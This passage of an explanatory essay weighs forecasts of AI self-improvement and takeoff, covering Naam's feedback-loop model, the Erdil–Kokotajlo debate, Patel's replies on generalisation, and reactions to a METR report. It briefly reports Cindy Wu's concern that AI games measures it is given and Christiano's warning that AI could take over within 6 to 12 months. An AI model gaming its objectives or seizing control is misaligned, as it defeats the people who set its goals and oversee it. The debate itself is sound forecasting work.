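That could explain a constant gap but not a widening one. Naam reported that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If the gap keeps widening, forecasts based on benchmark trends will put SAR too early. Repeated measurements on a fixed set of real research tasks would show whether it does.

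### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Even if AI has sped up research, the speedup might not keep growing. In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

In a simplified model of the feedback loop, each gain in AI capability speeds up research enough to produce a further gain r times as large. An initial gain of 1 then grows to 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1 and has no limit if r is 1 or more. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11% to 25% to what people and chips would have achieved without it.

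Naam still expected extraordinarily fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. He pointed out that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, published less than six weeks later, considerably weakens his argument that there were no signs of acceleration. The rest of his case could still hold. AI could raise the pace to 1.7 times its old level without raising it further, whereas the takeoff in the forecast requires each improvement to raise the pace again.

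Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had similar doubts. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published on November 27 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI would improve itself explosively on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. His median for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo replied that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot, though he was uncertain about this.

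Data from 2027 should help distinguish these views. If the feedback is weak, Anthropic's AECI scores should keep rising at about their recent rate of 29 points a year while the supply of chips grows as usual. If Kokotajlo is right, that rate should keep increasing.

### From AI research to everything else

Even if SAR arrives in 2027, the forecasters' 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends on AI moving quickly from AI research to all other expert work. Tadepalli argued that METR's report contains no evidence about that step. People who expect superintelligence later often dispute that it would be quick, because they think outside constraints, such as the need to collect data in other fields, would slow AI down even after it had automated AI research. Tadepalli found this generally plausible but said he had not thought about it enough to argue for it.

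Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Kokotajlo and Erdil spoke, answered similar objections two days after Tadepalli's post. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argued that better learning methods tend to work in many fields. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. Reasoning models began with high-school mathematics and simple programming problems and later became useful much more widely.

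Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can pursue without gaming them. Patel answered that general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Researchers could also test whether an AI that knows only texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

On the data problem, he described a study he had run with a Princeton student, using computing power worth tens of thousands of dollars or more. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data contributed more than better designs to the improvement in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The data had improved mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter it and generate synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers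 do this work without being experts in other fields, so an AI doing research could presumably do it too.

That is a good answer for text that already exists or that AI can generate, but it is less convincing for knowledge that few people have written down, such as how an experienced engineer notices that a machine is about to fail. Patel conceded that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, but it can't be his video editor. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, after which AI would be general in the way people are.

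In Patel's November 27 episode, Kokotajlo also predicted that limitations such as AI's need for large amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerated. TED-AI can follow SAR within months only if he is right, but METR's evidence from Anthropic does not test this prediction. A better test is whether new models improve at work for which companies have gathered little training data, such as video editing or mechanical design, nearly as fast as they improve at programming.

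### Those who moved earlier, and those who stopped short

Other people who responded to METR's report expected rapid progress. Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's weakness at basic learning made it much less useful at work, but he now expected superintelligence by 2030. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and said that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. His takeover warning describes a possibility, so it isn't directly comparable to the project's median dates.

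OpenAI's own plans are slower than the project's forecast. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for a full automated AI researcher was March 2028.

Mowshowitz, whose position fell between those of the forecasters and their critics, thought the revisions went in the right direction but put the chance of SAR in 2027 not far below 50%. If nobody slowed AI down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thought many of them were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal progress for months.

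Mowshowitz's practical advice depends little on the exact probability. He wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Kokotajlo also allowed that full automation might come in 2028 or 2029. His "slightly more likely than not" is very close to Mowshowitz's estimate, so whether SAR arrives in 2027 will do little to show which of them had the better forecast.
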